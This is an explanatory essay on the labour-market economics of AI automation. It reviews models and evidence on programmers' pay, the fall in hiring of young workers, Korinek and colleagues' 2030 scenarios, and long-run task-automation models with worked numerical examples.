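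For a sector as small as software, η is close to σ, the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else. If σ is 0.5, the value at which unlimited software would benefit the economy by at most 2%, then programmers also lose from partial automation. Anyone who expects AI to create more programming jobs by making software cheaper is assuming an elasticity above one, which would also make software more important to the economy. Spending on software has recently risen even as its price has fallen, which suggests a high η, though firms may have wanted more software for other reasons.

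### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The analysis so far has treated all programmers as identical. David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) instead distinguishes between tasks that need more or less training. Experts can do all the tasks in a job, but beginners can do only the simple ones. If machines take over the simple tasks, the remaining job is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises while employment falls. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls while employment may rise.

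Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed over the past forty years. 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, reports that employment of accounting clerks fell 32% while their pay rose 39%, and employment of inventory clerks rose 175% while their pay fell 13%. Software did the accounting clerks' arithmetic and left them the problem-solving, but it took over much of the inventory clerks' record-keeping and left them work that needed less training.

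Programmers' pay could rise or fall, depending on which parts of the job AI does. If AI writes routine code and people still do the design and fix the difficult bugs, there will be fewer programmers and they will be paid more. If AI does the difficult engineering and people only describe what they want, many more people could make software, and the wage premium for knowing how to program would shrink.

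Averages for an occupation also hide differences between its members. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who have different skills at each task but must do every task in their job. Suppose a developer's job is half coding and half working with customers, and the value of the work is the developer's skill at one multiplied by their skill at the other. Ana is three times as good as average at coding and average with customers, so her work is worth 3 × 1 = 3. Ben is average at coding and twice as good as average with customers, so his work is worth 1 × 2 = 2. Once AI does the coding for both at the average level, Ana's work is worth 1 and Ben's is still worth 2.

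Freund and Mann estimate workers' skills from American career histories. Someone's pay as an economist and as a software engineer, for example, helps show how well they write and code, because the two jobs reward different mixtures of skills. When language models take over information-processing tasks in the simulation, people who chose their job because they were good at those tasks leave and lose pay. Colleagues who are good with customers or at coordination gain, and newcomers whom the automated tasks had kept out gain the most. The average wage in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people work there. The simulation's most exposed jobs are in offices, so its numbers do not apply to programmers, but a rise in programmers' average wage would likewise not show that existing programmers had gained.

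### How much programming AI does

AI can now do much of the coding. In October 2026 Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a test that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the company's comparison.

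The score is not an estimate of *a*, because coding is only part of a programmer's job and someone has to check which half of the AI's changes are good. But AI can also save time on a change that it cannot finish alone. Firms take time to adopt AI, too. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms in a Federal Reserve survey used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier.

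### Fewer beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed recent data on employment by age. It uses monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, with software developers in the most exposed group.

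Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide loss of jobs.

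The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Using a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in such use (a typical difference between occupations). Where people mostly use AI to improve their own work, employment of workers over 40 was slightly higher.

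The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, including accountants and receptionists. The evidence for programmers alone is thinner but similar. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that young developers' employment fell 20% while American software job listings rose 15%, with senior and AI-related roles leading the recovery. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code for a 27% fall in job adverts for beginner developers over four years. Autor and Thompson would predict fewer beginners and steady demand for experience if AI were taking the simpler tasks.

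The effect is smaller in other data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. The gap in the ADP data over the same period is 13.2 points. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, where many programmers work, the two sources have similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points.

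*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, to official pay records. It found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI could do much programming by itself. The study also compares people who already had jobs, so it would tell us little about graduates who weren't hired.

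### Pay for those who remain

Several news reports say that the remaining developers are earning far more. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) gives the rise in software pay as 46% since 2021, but that figure covers advertised pay in all of the most AI-exposed occupations, not just software. It comes from a September 2026 report by the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. In the least exposed occupations, advertised pay rose 25%.

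Much of the difference comes from a change in which jobs firms advertise. In the most exposed occupations, the share of adverts for beginners fell from 29% to 10% between 2021 and 2026, while the share for senior staff rose from 22% to 47%. If beginners earn 100, senior staff 200 and everyone else 150, this shift would raise average advertised pay by 15% even if salaries at each level stayed the same. Indeed's economists estimate that exposed jobs have gained a pay premium of about 5.7% since ChatGPT, which shrinks to about 2.4% when they compare jobs of the same seniority.

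But some of the rise is real. Advertised pay for senior staff rose 45% in exposed occupations and 28% elsewhere. Part of this may be because firms are training fewer beginners, which later leaves fewer experienced people to hire. Indeed's chief executive calls this a "vicious cycle".

Advertised pay also differs from what current employees receive. People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth* describes another Indeed study, in which more than half of employees in AI-exposed roles said their earnings had stagnated or fallen over the past year, while most employers said they paid more for new staff with AI skills. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in the payroll data that real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs for people who stayed with their employer, and modestly faster for newly hired older workers. Both differences are small compared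 with the change in employment. HR Dive reports another Indeed analysis, in which advertised pay for hourly software jobs fell.

Surprisingly, the payroll data also show that young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT's release, although the gap later narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have mainly stopped hiring lower-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of the young developers who remained. Their data cover only base salary, but programmers often receive a large part of their income as shares and bonuses.

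*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a gloomier study by the investment firm Apollo, finds that real wage growth since 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. But only 11 of the 321 occupations studied count as heavy users, and the losses are concentrated among low earners. The study finds no significant effect for the highest-paid workers, who would include most programmers.

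凤凰网 also reports an objection from Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, that applies to any comparison between occupations. If AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings elsewhere and raise other workers' pay. Programmers' pay would then fall relative to those workers' pay, even if it had not dropped itself.

### Interest rates, overhiring and taxes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from starting projects that are slow to pay off, as software projects often are. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A change in tax law in 2022 stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately. Each of these would have reduced programmer hiring even without AI.

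Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. The adjustment reduced the decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But it relies on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work.

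Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell back to its 2018 and 2019 level by late 2022. It has since fallen about another 17 points, and it kept falling after interest rates had stabilised and begun to decline. A correction to pandemic overhiring would probably have stopped sooner.

Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the decline shrinks from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. It could also mean that AI is replacing the knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

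In their strongest check, they drop computer occupations or technology firms from the data, and the gap remains almost as large. This is good evidence that something beyond the technology industry's troubles is reducing hiring of young people. The check is much less useful for understanding programmers, because it excludes most of them. Rising interest rates, earlier overhiring and the tax change all affected software firms within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and the published figures do not show how much of the fall in programmers' hiring each caused.

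## AI takes over much office work but not manual work

If AI changes only software, a programmer who loses work to it can look for another office job. If AI also takes over much of accounting, marketing, legal research and customer service, those jobs shrink too. The jobs that grow are mostly manual ones, such as wiring houses, driving and cooking, which many office workers have never done. Pay then depends on how quickly people can move between office and manual work, as well as on what AI can do.

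*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through this case for the United States up to January 2030. It calculates output, pay and unemployment in three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme. The scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. Most results are comparisons with a "no-AI path", on which the economy grows 2% a year.

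### Two groups of workers

The model has two groups of occupations. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. The other group includes builders, electricians, cooks, cleaners, drivers and factory workers. AI can do tasks only in the cognitive group.

As in the example economy, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. But labour starts with only 60% of income and capital with 40%, so buildings, vehicles and machines already matter before AI arrives. AI also takes over part of a task at a time. For example, it may review some contracts while lawyers review the rest.

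When the rental price of machines and buildings rises by 1%, their supply grows by 3%. Because the supply is limited, the owners of this capital get part of the gain from AI. If the supply were unlimited, the rental price would never rise, and workers would eventually get the whole gain.

People move slowly between the two groups. Each month some workers quit or lose their jobs, and some of the unemployed find work. Someone who looks for a job outside their own group is less likely to get it than a person with experience there. In normal times their chance is 17% as large, which fits survey data showing that about one in seven people who find a job change groups. Korinek and colleagues lower this figure to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because managers and professionals rarely leave office work even now and switching is harder when many people try at once. Nobody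 can measure the right number yet, because AI has not displaced enough workers.

Pay in the cognitive group falls slowly, each year by half of the gap between its current level and the level at which firms would employ everyone in the group. Until the gap closes, firms lay people off.

### The five inputs

Each scenario consists mainly of values for five inputs. The first is reach, the share of people's work that AI affects, weighted by each task's pay before AI. The second is use, the share of this work that people or firms actually do with AI. The third is the productivity gain in the work done with AI.

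The fourth input is the automation share. AI augments work when it drafts a letter that a person finishes, because the person keeps the task. If AI handles the letter alone, it automates the work and the task passes to capital. The last input is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
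| Reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity with AI, compared with a person alone | 1.35 to 1.57 times | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI's work that is automated | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Reach multiplied by use gives the share of people's work that AI does. That share was 1.4% in mid-2026, and by 2030 it is 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, the 30% equals almost half of all cognitive work.

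The starting values rest on some evidence, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. For reach, Korinek and colleagues use the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude at work. For use, they choose a figure below the 18% of firms that used AI in late 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey, because those firms use it for only a few tasks. The productivity gains come from field trials and firms that adopted AI early.

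The automation share is especially uncertain. About half of the conversations on Claude's website look like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use by firms that connect Claude to their own programs. Yet Peter McCrory, one of the paper's five authors, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that current use looked more like a boost to skilled workers than mass replacement, according to 赵's Chinese account of the discussion, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. Both can be true, because workers can hand over some tasks and still do the rest of their jobs.

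### Three results for 2030

| January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, against the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wage, against the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wage, against the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average wage, against the no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
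| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, against the no-AI path | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, against the no-AI path | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

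The modest scenario would be hard to notice in national statistics. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7% the United States reached in 1999, during the internet boom, and the labour share falls in four years by almost as much as it did in the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a whole earn almost exactly the same, because cognitive workers lose about as much as other workers gain. For every $100 of income without AI, cognitive workers would receive about $37, other workers $23 and the owners of capital $40. With AI, the total rises to $132, of which cognitive workers receive about $26, other workers $34 and capital owners $73 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

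Without AI, pay would have grown about 6% between mid-2026 and January 2030. Cognitive pay ends 11.5% below that path. That leaves it about 6% lower than in mid-2026, and there are far fewer jobs.

### Why pay rises outside the office

If AI produces designs and permit applications quickly and cheaply, a construction firm can start more projects. Each project needs as much wiring and roofing as before, and AI doesn't speed up that work, so the firm wants more electricians and roofers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model, also uses the example of a construction firm.

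Output in the extreme scenario is 32% above the no-AI path. AI has not made workers outside the cognitive group any faster, so if their wages stayed the same, firms would want about 32% more of them. But their employment rises only about 14%, so their wage has to rise until firms make do with fewer people, for example by choosing simpler buildings. With σ at 0.5, a 1% rise in the wage reduces the labour that firms want by about 0.5%. The wage therefore has to reach (1.32/1.14)² = 1.34 times its old level, which matches the 33.6% rise in the table.

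Manual wages rise because manual work has become scarce relative to everything else and because too few people can move into it in time. Solving the model's equations for an economy in which workers switch groups freely shows how much each cause matters.

| Extreme scenario, 2030 | No AI | Slow switching | Free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive jobs, per 100 people in the labour force | 60 | 47 | 46 |
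| Other jobs | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| Unemployed | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Cognitive wage, against the no-AI path | | −11.5% | +7% |
| Other wage, against the no-AI path | | +33.6% | +7% |
| GDP, against the no-AI path | | +32% | +44% |

If workers could switch occupations freely, both groups would earn about 7% more than without AI. Cognitive occupations lose nearly as many jobs either way, but with slow switching the other occupations have taken on only 5 more people per 100 when they could use 14. Most of the 33.6% is therefore a premium for already working as an electrician or a cook when demand rises. As people retrained and moved, that premium would shrink and cognitive pay would recover.

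### Lower pay or more unemployment

How cognitive workers bear the loss depends on how fast their pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with different speeds.

| Share of the pay gap that remains after a year | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment | Other wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pay adjusts at once) | −42.2% | 2.6% | +70.1% |
| 50% (the main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +33.6% |
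| 75% | −2.9% | 21.7% | +25.8% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% | +21.1% |

If pay adjusts at once, almost all cognitive workers keep cognitive jobs, but they earn little more than half of what those jobs would otherwise have paid. Hardly anyone has to move to the other occupations, so pay there rises even more. If pay adjusts very slowly, cognitive workers who keep their jobs lose no pay, but one in four is unemployed.

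Evidence supports both slow and fast wage adjustment. Employers rarely cut the pay of current staff and usually revise it once a year. New employees' pay follows productivity much more closely, and people who lose their jobs and find new ones typically earn 10% to 20% less. The main case assumes a speed between these, on the argument that employers adjust pay faster when a change is large, visible and permanent. The 11.5% fall in pay is therefore one point in a wide range, and it understates the harm because it leaves out the 17.9% unemployment.

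The economy's gain is almost three times the cognitive group's loss. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare together, would restore the group's income and still leave everyone else better off. No country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

### Scarce machines and the average wage

AI needs data centres, chips and power plants, and their prices rise when firms all want them at once. Korinek and colleagues use the substantial scenario to show how much these higher prices reduce workers' gains.

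In that scenario AI does 12% of people's work (0.30 × 0.40) and cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36%. The saving is 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054, or 5.4% of what firms used to pay for labour. If firms can rent all the machines they want at the old price, the owners of capital earn no more per machine, so competition passes the saving to workers and the wage rises 5.5%. The 0.1-point difference comes from rounding and a slightly faster flow of new ideas.

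When the supply of capital is limited, its rental price rises 4.6%. Capital receives 40% of income, so this increase uses 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018, or 1.8% of all income. Labour receives the other 60%, so the saving from AI is 0.6 × 0.054 = 0.032, or 3.2% of all income. The remaining 1.4% goes to workers, whose wages rise by 0.014 / 0.6, or about 2.4%. This shortcut is accurate only for small changes, and the exact rise is 1.9%. The limited supply of capital reduces workers' gain by about two-thirds.

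The average wage in the main results rises slightly more, 2.1%, because they allow for unemployment and slow switching. How easily the economy adds capital makes a large difference to it:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | GDP, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% | +21.3% |
| 3% (the main case) | +2.1% | +9.7% | +32.4% |
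| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% | +37.2% |
| Unlimited, at a constant price | +5.6% | +30.1% | +43.3% |

The main case assumes more new capital than past saving suggests, which favours workers. Korinek and colleagues use a figure of 3%, half a published very-long-run estimate of 6%, but admit that this is still more than five years of saving at past rates would produce. They argue that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors worldwide finance and firms can build in a year or two. That is reasonable for chips but less so for power stations. If the true figure is nearer 1%, AI lowers the average wage in both scenarios.

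In the worst combination they report, AI advances as in the substantial scenario, but it automates 90% of the work it does, no new tasks appear, switching is as hard as in the extreme scenario, and capital responds by only 1%. GDP is 7.2% higher, and total labour income is lower by 4.3% of GDP. Compensating the cognitive group for its losses would take 84% of the economy's gain.

### Why other estimates differ

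Jones and Tonetti apply their formula for infinite automation to all cognitive work, which they suppose accounts for a third of GDP, half of labour's roughly two-thirds. If AI does this work with unlimited productivity and σ is 0.3, they find that GDP rises by 18%, though the formula gives nearly 19%. This should be a ceiling, but the GDP gain in the extreme scenario exceeds it, even though AI there does only half of the cognitive work and is 2.2 times as productive as a person.

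The example economy gives a much larger number. If machines do a third of all tasks (b = 1/3) and there are 99 machines per worker (X = 99), output is 1/(0.001 + 0.444), or about 2.24. The wage is also about 2.24, so pay more than doubles.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Extreme scenario | Example economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI does | All cognitive work, 1/3 of GDP | 30% of people's work, 18% of GDP | 1/3 of all tasks |
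| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Displaced workers | Add nothing elsewhere | Some switch, many are unemployed | All switch at once |
| Other capital | Fixed | Total capital grows 56% | None exists |
| Output | +18% | +32% | +124% |

Part of the difference comes from σ. Jones and Tonetti's gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, 14% if it were 0.25, and 238% if it were 0.75. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, though they use different values. The 0.5 originally comes from an estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations.

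The rest comes from what happens to everything AI does not do. Jones and Tonetti hold this fixed, as in the software case. In the example economy, the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1.5 times as much labour. This raises the gain from 50% to 125%, or to 124% with 99 machines instead of infinitely many. In the extreme scenario, only some people move, but the capital stock is 56% larger. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital do not explain, rises only 13%, so most of the growth in GDP comes from the additional capital.

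The example economy's wage of 2.24 depends on leaving out buildings and vehicles. Suppose instead that cognitive work, manual work and existing capital each earn a third of income, with σ at 0.5. AI makes cognitive work unlimited, and every office worker moves into manual work, doubling it. The reciprocals now add up to 0 + (1/3)/2 + 1/3 = 1/2, so output doubles. But labour's share falls from two-thirds to one-third, so total wages stay the same. The average wage doesn't rise because twice as many manual workers share the same cranes and lorries. If existing capital doubled as well, output would triple and the wage would be 2.25 times its old level.

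The 18% gain comes with a large redistribution. As with free software, everyone else receives the income that the automated work used to earn, but here that income is a third of GDP instead of 2%. The incomes of manual workers and the owners of other capital rise by nearly 80%, while office workers who cannot find other work earn nothing.

### Limits of the model

Robots are the most important omission. Pay outside the cognitive group rises because AI cannot wire a house or clean a hotel room. If robots could do such work before 2030, they would compete with the workers whose scarcity drives up pay, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

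The model also divides workers into only two groups, so surgeons, schoolteachers and telemarketers all count as cognitive workers and earn the same wage. Anthropic's guide suggests that coders might become electricians or nurses, but the paper puts registered nurses in the cognitive group, the one that loses jobs. The model doesn't distinguish beginners from experts within each group, so it cannot show the gap between young and experienced workers that payroll data already suggest.

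In the model, office and manual workers start from the same wage, and a person who switches immediately earns the full wage of the new group. In the extreme scenario, an office worker who becomes a roofer in 2030 earns about 50% more than colleagues who stayed in office work. In reality, people who switch lose the value of their experience and often start at the bottom. Although the model makes it hard to find a new job, it overstates the wage in that job and so understates the losses of people who move.

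Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 even between AI and people doing the same task, which is also questionable because it makes their work complements. A client would probably see a contract reviewed by AI and one reviewed by a lawyer as close substitutes. If so, cheap AI reviews would draw work away from lawyers, and cognitive pay would fall further than in the table.

Other omissions could make the model's output figures too high or too low. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, because a fixed share of GDP goes to research. This adds just 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030 in the extreme scenario, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the effect a likely lower bound. The model also has no recessions, in which laid-off office workers would spend less and waiters would lose their jobs as a result. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might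 reshape the economy* notes that the scenarios also leave out political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres.

In the extreme scenario, AI is still spreading in January 2030, when the economy is growing 15% a year and an eighth of the labour force is unemployed. Current data cannot show which scenario is closest to reality, because all three start from the same mid-2026 values and hardly diverge before the end of 2027.

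Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers imply roughly the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path. But the answers depend heavily on the question. The typical respondent expects AI to be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, going by a list of eight tasks that range from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Asked about their own working hours, cognitive workers put the figure at 27%.

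The paper's five authors wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and some of their evidence on AI use comes from Claude usage records. Anthropic gains if people expect AI to be powerful, though a forecast of mass unemployment among office workers is poor publicity. The paper states its equations and assumptions in full, so other economists can change the inputs and recalculate. Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

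## Nearly everything is automated and a few tasks still need people

In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI does almost half of all cognitive work but cannot wire a house or cook a meal. Suppose robots then learn most manual work too, so machines do 90% or 95% of all tasks. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that might still need people for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

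People who do a twentieth of the tasks don't necessarily earn a twentieth of the income. Their pay depends on how many machines there are, how many people can do the remaining tasks, and how long those tasks still need people.

### Why the remaining work can pay so well

A pound of corn kernels costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (Benjamin Jones, 2026) uses this example to show where the money goes when machines do part of the work extremely well. Combine harvesters have made the harvest cheap, so most of the $4 pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, which still need a lot of labour. The whole economy changed in the same way over two centuries. Farming once employed 80% to 90% of American workers and now employs less than 2%, yet real income per worker is about 25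 times what it was in the late 18th century.

In the example economy, suppose there are 99 machines per worker (X = 99) and machines do 90% of tasks. Each machine task gets 99/0.9 = 110 units of work, and each human task gets 1/0.1 = 10. Output is 55. When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, an extra unit of work on a task is worth

(output / amount of that task already done)²

One more unit of a human task is worth (55/10)², or about 30, which is the wage. One more unit of a machine task is worth (55/110)², or 0.25. A worker and a machine do the same amount of work, but the worker earns 121 times as much because machines cannot do the tasks that are in short supply.

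| Share of tasks machines do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 80% | 21.5 | 18.5 | 86% |
| 90% | 55 | 30 | 55% |
| 95% | 86 | 18.5 | 22% |
| 98% | 99 | 3.9 | 4% |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 1% |

If machines were unlimited, the wage would be 1/(1−b)², where b is the share of tasks that machines do, so it would be 100 at 90% automation and 400 at 95%. With 99 machines per worker, the wage stops rising once machines do 90% of tasks.

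### Why the wage falls after its peak

When automation goes from 90% to 95%, workers are spread over half as many tasks, so each of those tasks gets 20 units of work instead of 10. Output rises only from 55 to 86, and the wage falls from 30 to (86/20)², or 18.5. To keep the wage at 30, output would have to double to 110.

Output less than doubles because human work is no longer the main limit on it. In the output formula, 1/(b²/X + (1−b)²), the human term is 0.0100 at 90% automation and the machine term is 0.0082. At 95%, the human term drops to 0.0025, but the machine term rises to 0.0091 because the same 99 machines have to cover more tasks. The machine term is now 78% of the sum of the two. Because machines are now scarce, the rent of a machine rises from 0.25 to 0.68, and their owners receive the income that used to go to scarce workers.

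When 99% of tasks are automated, every task gets 100 units of work, whether people or machines do it. A machine then costs as much as a worker, so firms have no reason to automate further, and the wage is back at 1.

With X machines per worker, the wage peaks when the share of tasks left to people, 1−b, equals 1/√(1+X). That share is 20% with 24 machines per worker, 10% with 99, and 5% with 399. The highest wage is 9 with 24 machines per worker and 110 with 399. Workers can therefore gain from automation far beyond 90% of tasks if firms build machines quickly enough.

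For any large number of machines, wages peak when the labour share has fallen to roughly 1−σ, which is about half when σ is 0.5 and about 70% when it is 0.3. The labour share in American business is already close to half, but this does not mean American wages are at their peak, because much of the income that doesn't go to workers has nothing to do with automation.

### When few people can do the remaining tasks

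So far, we have assumed that anyone in the example economy can do any of the remaining tasks. Suppose instead that machines do 95% of tasks and only 5% of workers can do the rest. These specialists spread over the remaining 5% of tasks, so each of those tasks gets one unit of work, as it did before automation. The other 95% of workers can only do what machines do, and with 99 machines per worker, they add so little that we can ignore their work.

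Output is 1/(0.0091 + 0.05), or 16.9. The specialists earn (16.9/1)², or about 286. Everyone else earns what a competing machine earns, about 0.03, which is 3% of their pay before automation, in an economy that produces 17 times as much.

| Workers who can do the remaining tasks | Output | Their pay | Everyone else's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 286 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 46 | 134 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 71 | 50 | 0.46 |
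| 100% | 86 | 18.5 | |

Gains in complementary jobs reach only people who can enter those jobs. When all workers could move freely, the wage never fell below its starting value of 1, because people left any task where machines were cheaper. The wages of workers who cannot move can fall below 1.

When only 5% of workers can do the remaining tasks, the other 95% earn almost nothing, yet the labour share is 85%, compared with 22% when everyone can do those tasks. Average pay is also high, at 14. Someone who saw only these national statistics might conclude that labour was doing very well. A transfer of about 5.5% of output would restore the other 95% to their old pay, so the economy could easily afford to compensate them.

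A wage of 286 would attract newcomers, so the gap would shrink if people could learn the work. Learning takes a few weeks for some tasks, such as looking after a patient at night, and years for others, such as electrical work. Almost nobody can retrain as a professional footballer. In Korinek and colleagues' model for 2030, some displaced office workers find manual jobs, so its results lie between the extremes of the table.

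Benjamin Jones uses the Captain Swing riots in England to show what happens when displaced workers have no other work to move to. Threshing machines spread quickly before 1830 and took away much of farm labourers' winter work. The labourers destroyed machines and burned buildings, but areas with more alternative employment had few riots or none. The labourers had also lost common land and could not vote, so the machines were only part of the cause.

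### How the share of human tasks changes over time

The example economy holds the number of machines and the share of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti let both change in a simulation of the American economy. Each year the economy invests 20% of its output in capital and spends a fixed share on research. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. As output grows, so does spending on research, which leads to more automation.

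They set σ at 0.3 and fit the model to the period from 1950 to 2023, when the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% to 81%, according to estimates from ChatGPT. They run two versions. In the private-business version, machines' productivity at a task grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in American private business as a whole. In the computer version, the gap is 9.5 points, the historical figure for the computer industry. This version applies that gap to every machine in the economy.

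Past data cannot show whether machines will eventually do everything, so Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions. In the first, people keep 3% of tasks permanently. In the second, machines take over every task by some date. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, because machines are useless at the last task and nearly useless at those just before it.

| Tasks left to people in the end | Labour share in the end | Private-business version | Computer version |
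|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Close to 100% | Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, then falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year |
| Ever fewer, but never none | About 64% | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |
| None | Zero | Growth explodes some time after 2100 | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

If 3% of tasks always need people, the economy becomes rich but almost stops growing, and workers end up with nearly all of its income. This happens because machine work becomes so abundant that only human work is scarce, and human productivity grows 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. If machines take over every task, output grows without limit and labour's share of it falls to zero.

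When the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking forever, better machines make their work cheaper, which lowers capital's share of income, while the spread of machines into new tasks raises it. These effects balance, so labour's share of income stays near 64%. Because the wage equals the labour share times output per worker, pay then grows as fast as the economy. This is the best long-run outcome for workers, even though machines do nearly everything.

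The 19% growth rate comes from the feedback between output and research. In the private-business version, each 1% of growth in total output eventually produces 0.95% of growth in output per person. The population grows 1% a year, so the long-run growth rate of output per person, g, has to satisfy g = 0.95 × (g + 1%), which gives 19%. This result is very sensitive to the 0.95, since using 0.90 instead gives 9%. In the computer version the number is 2.06, and no positive growth rate satisfies the equation. Growth then keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite, so the model must have left out some limit, such as energy or land.

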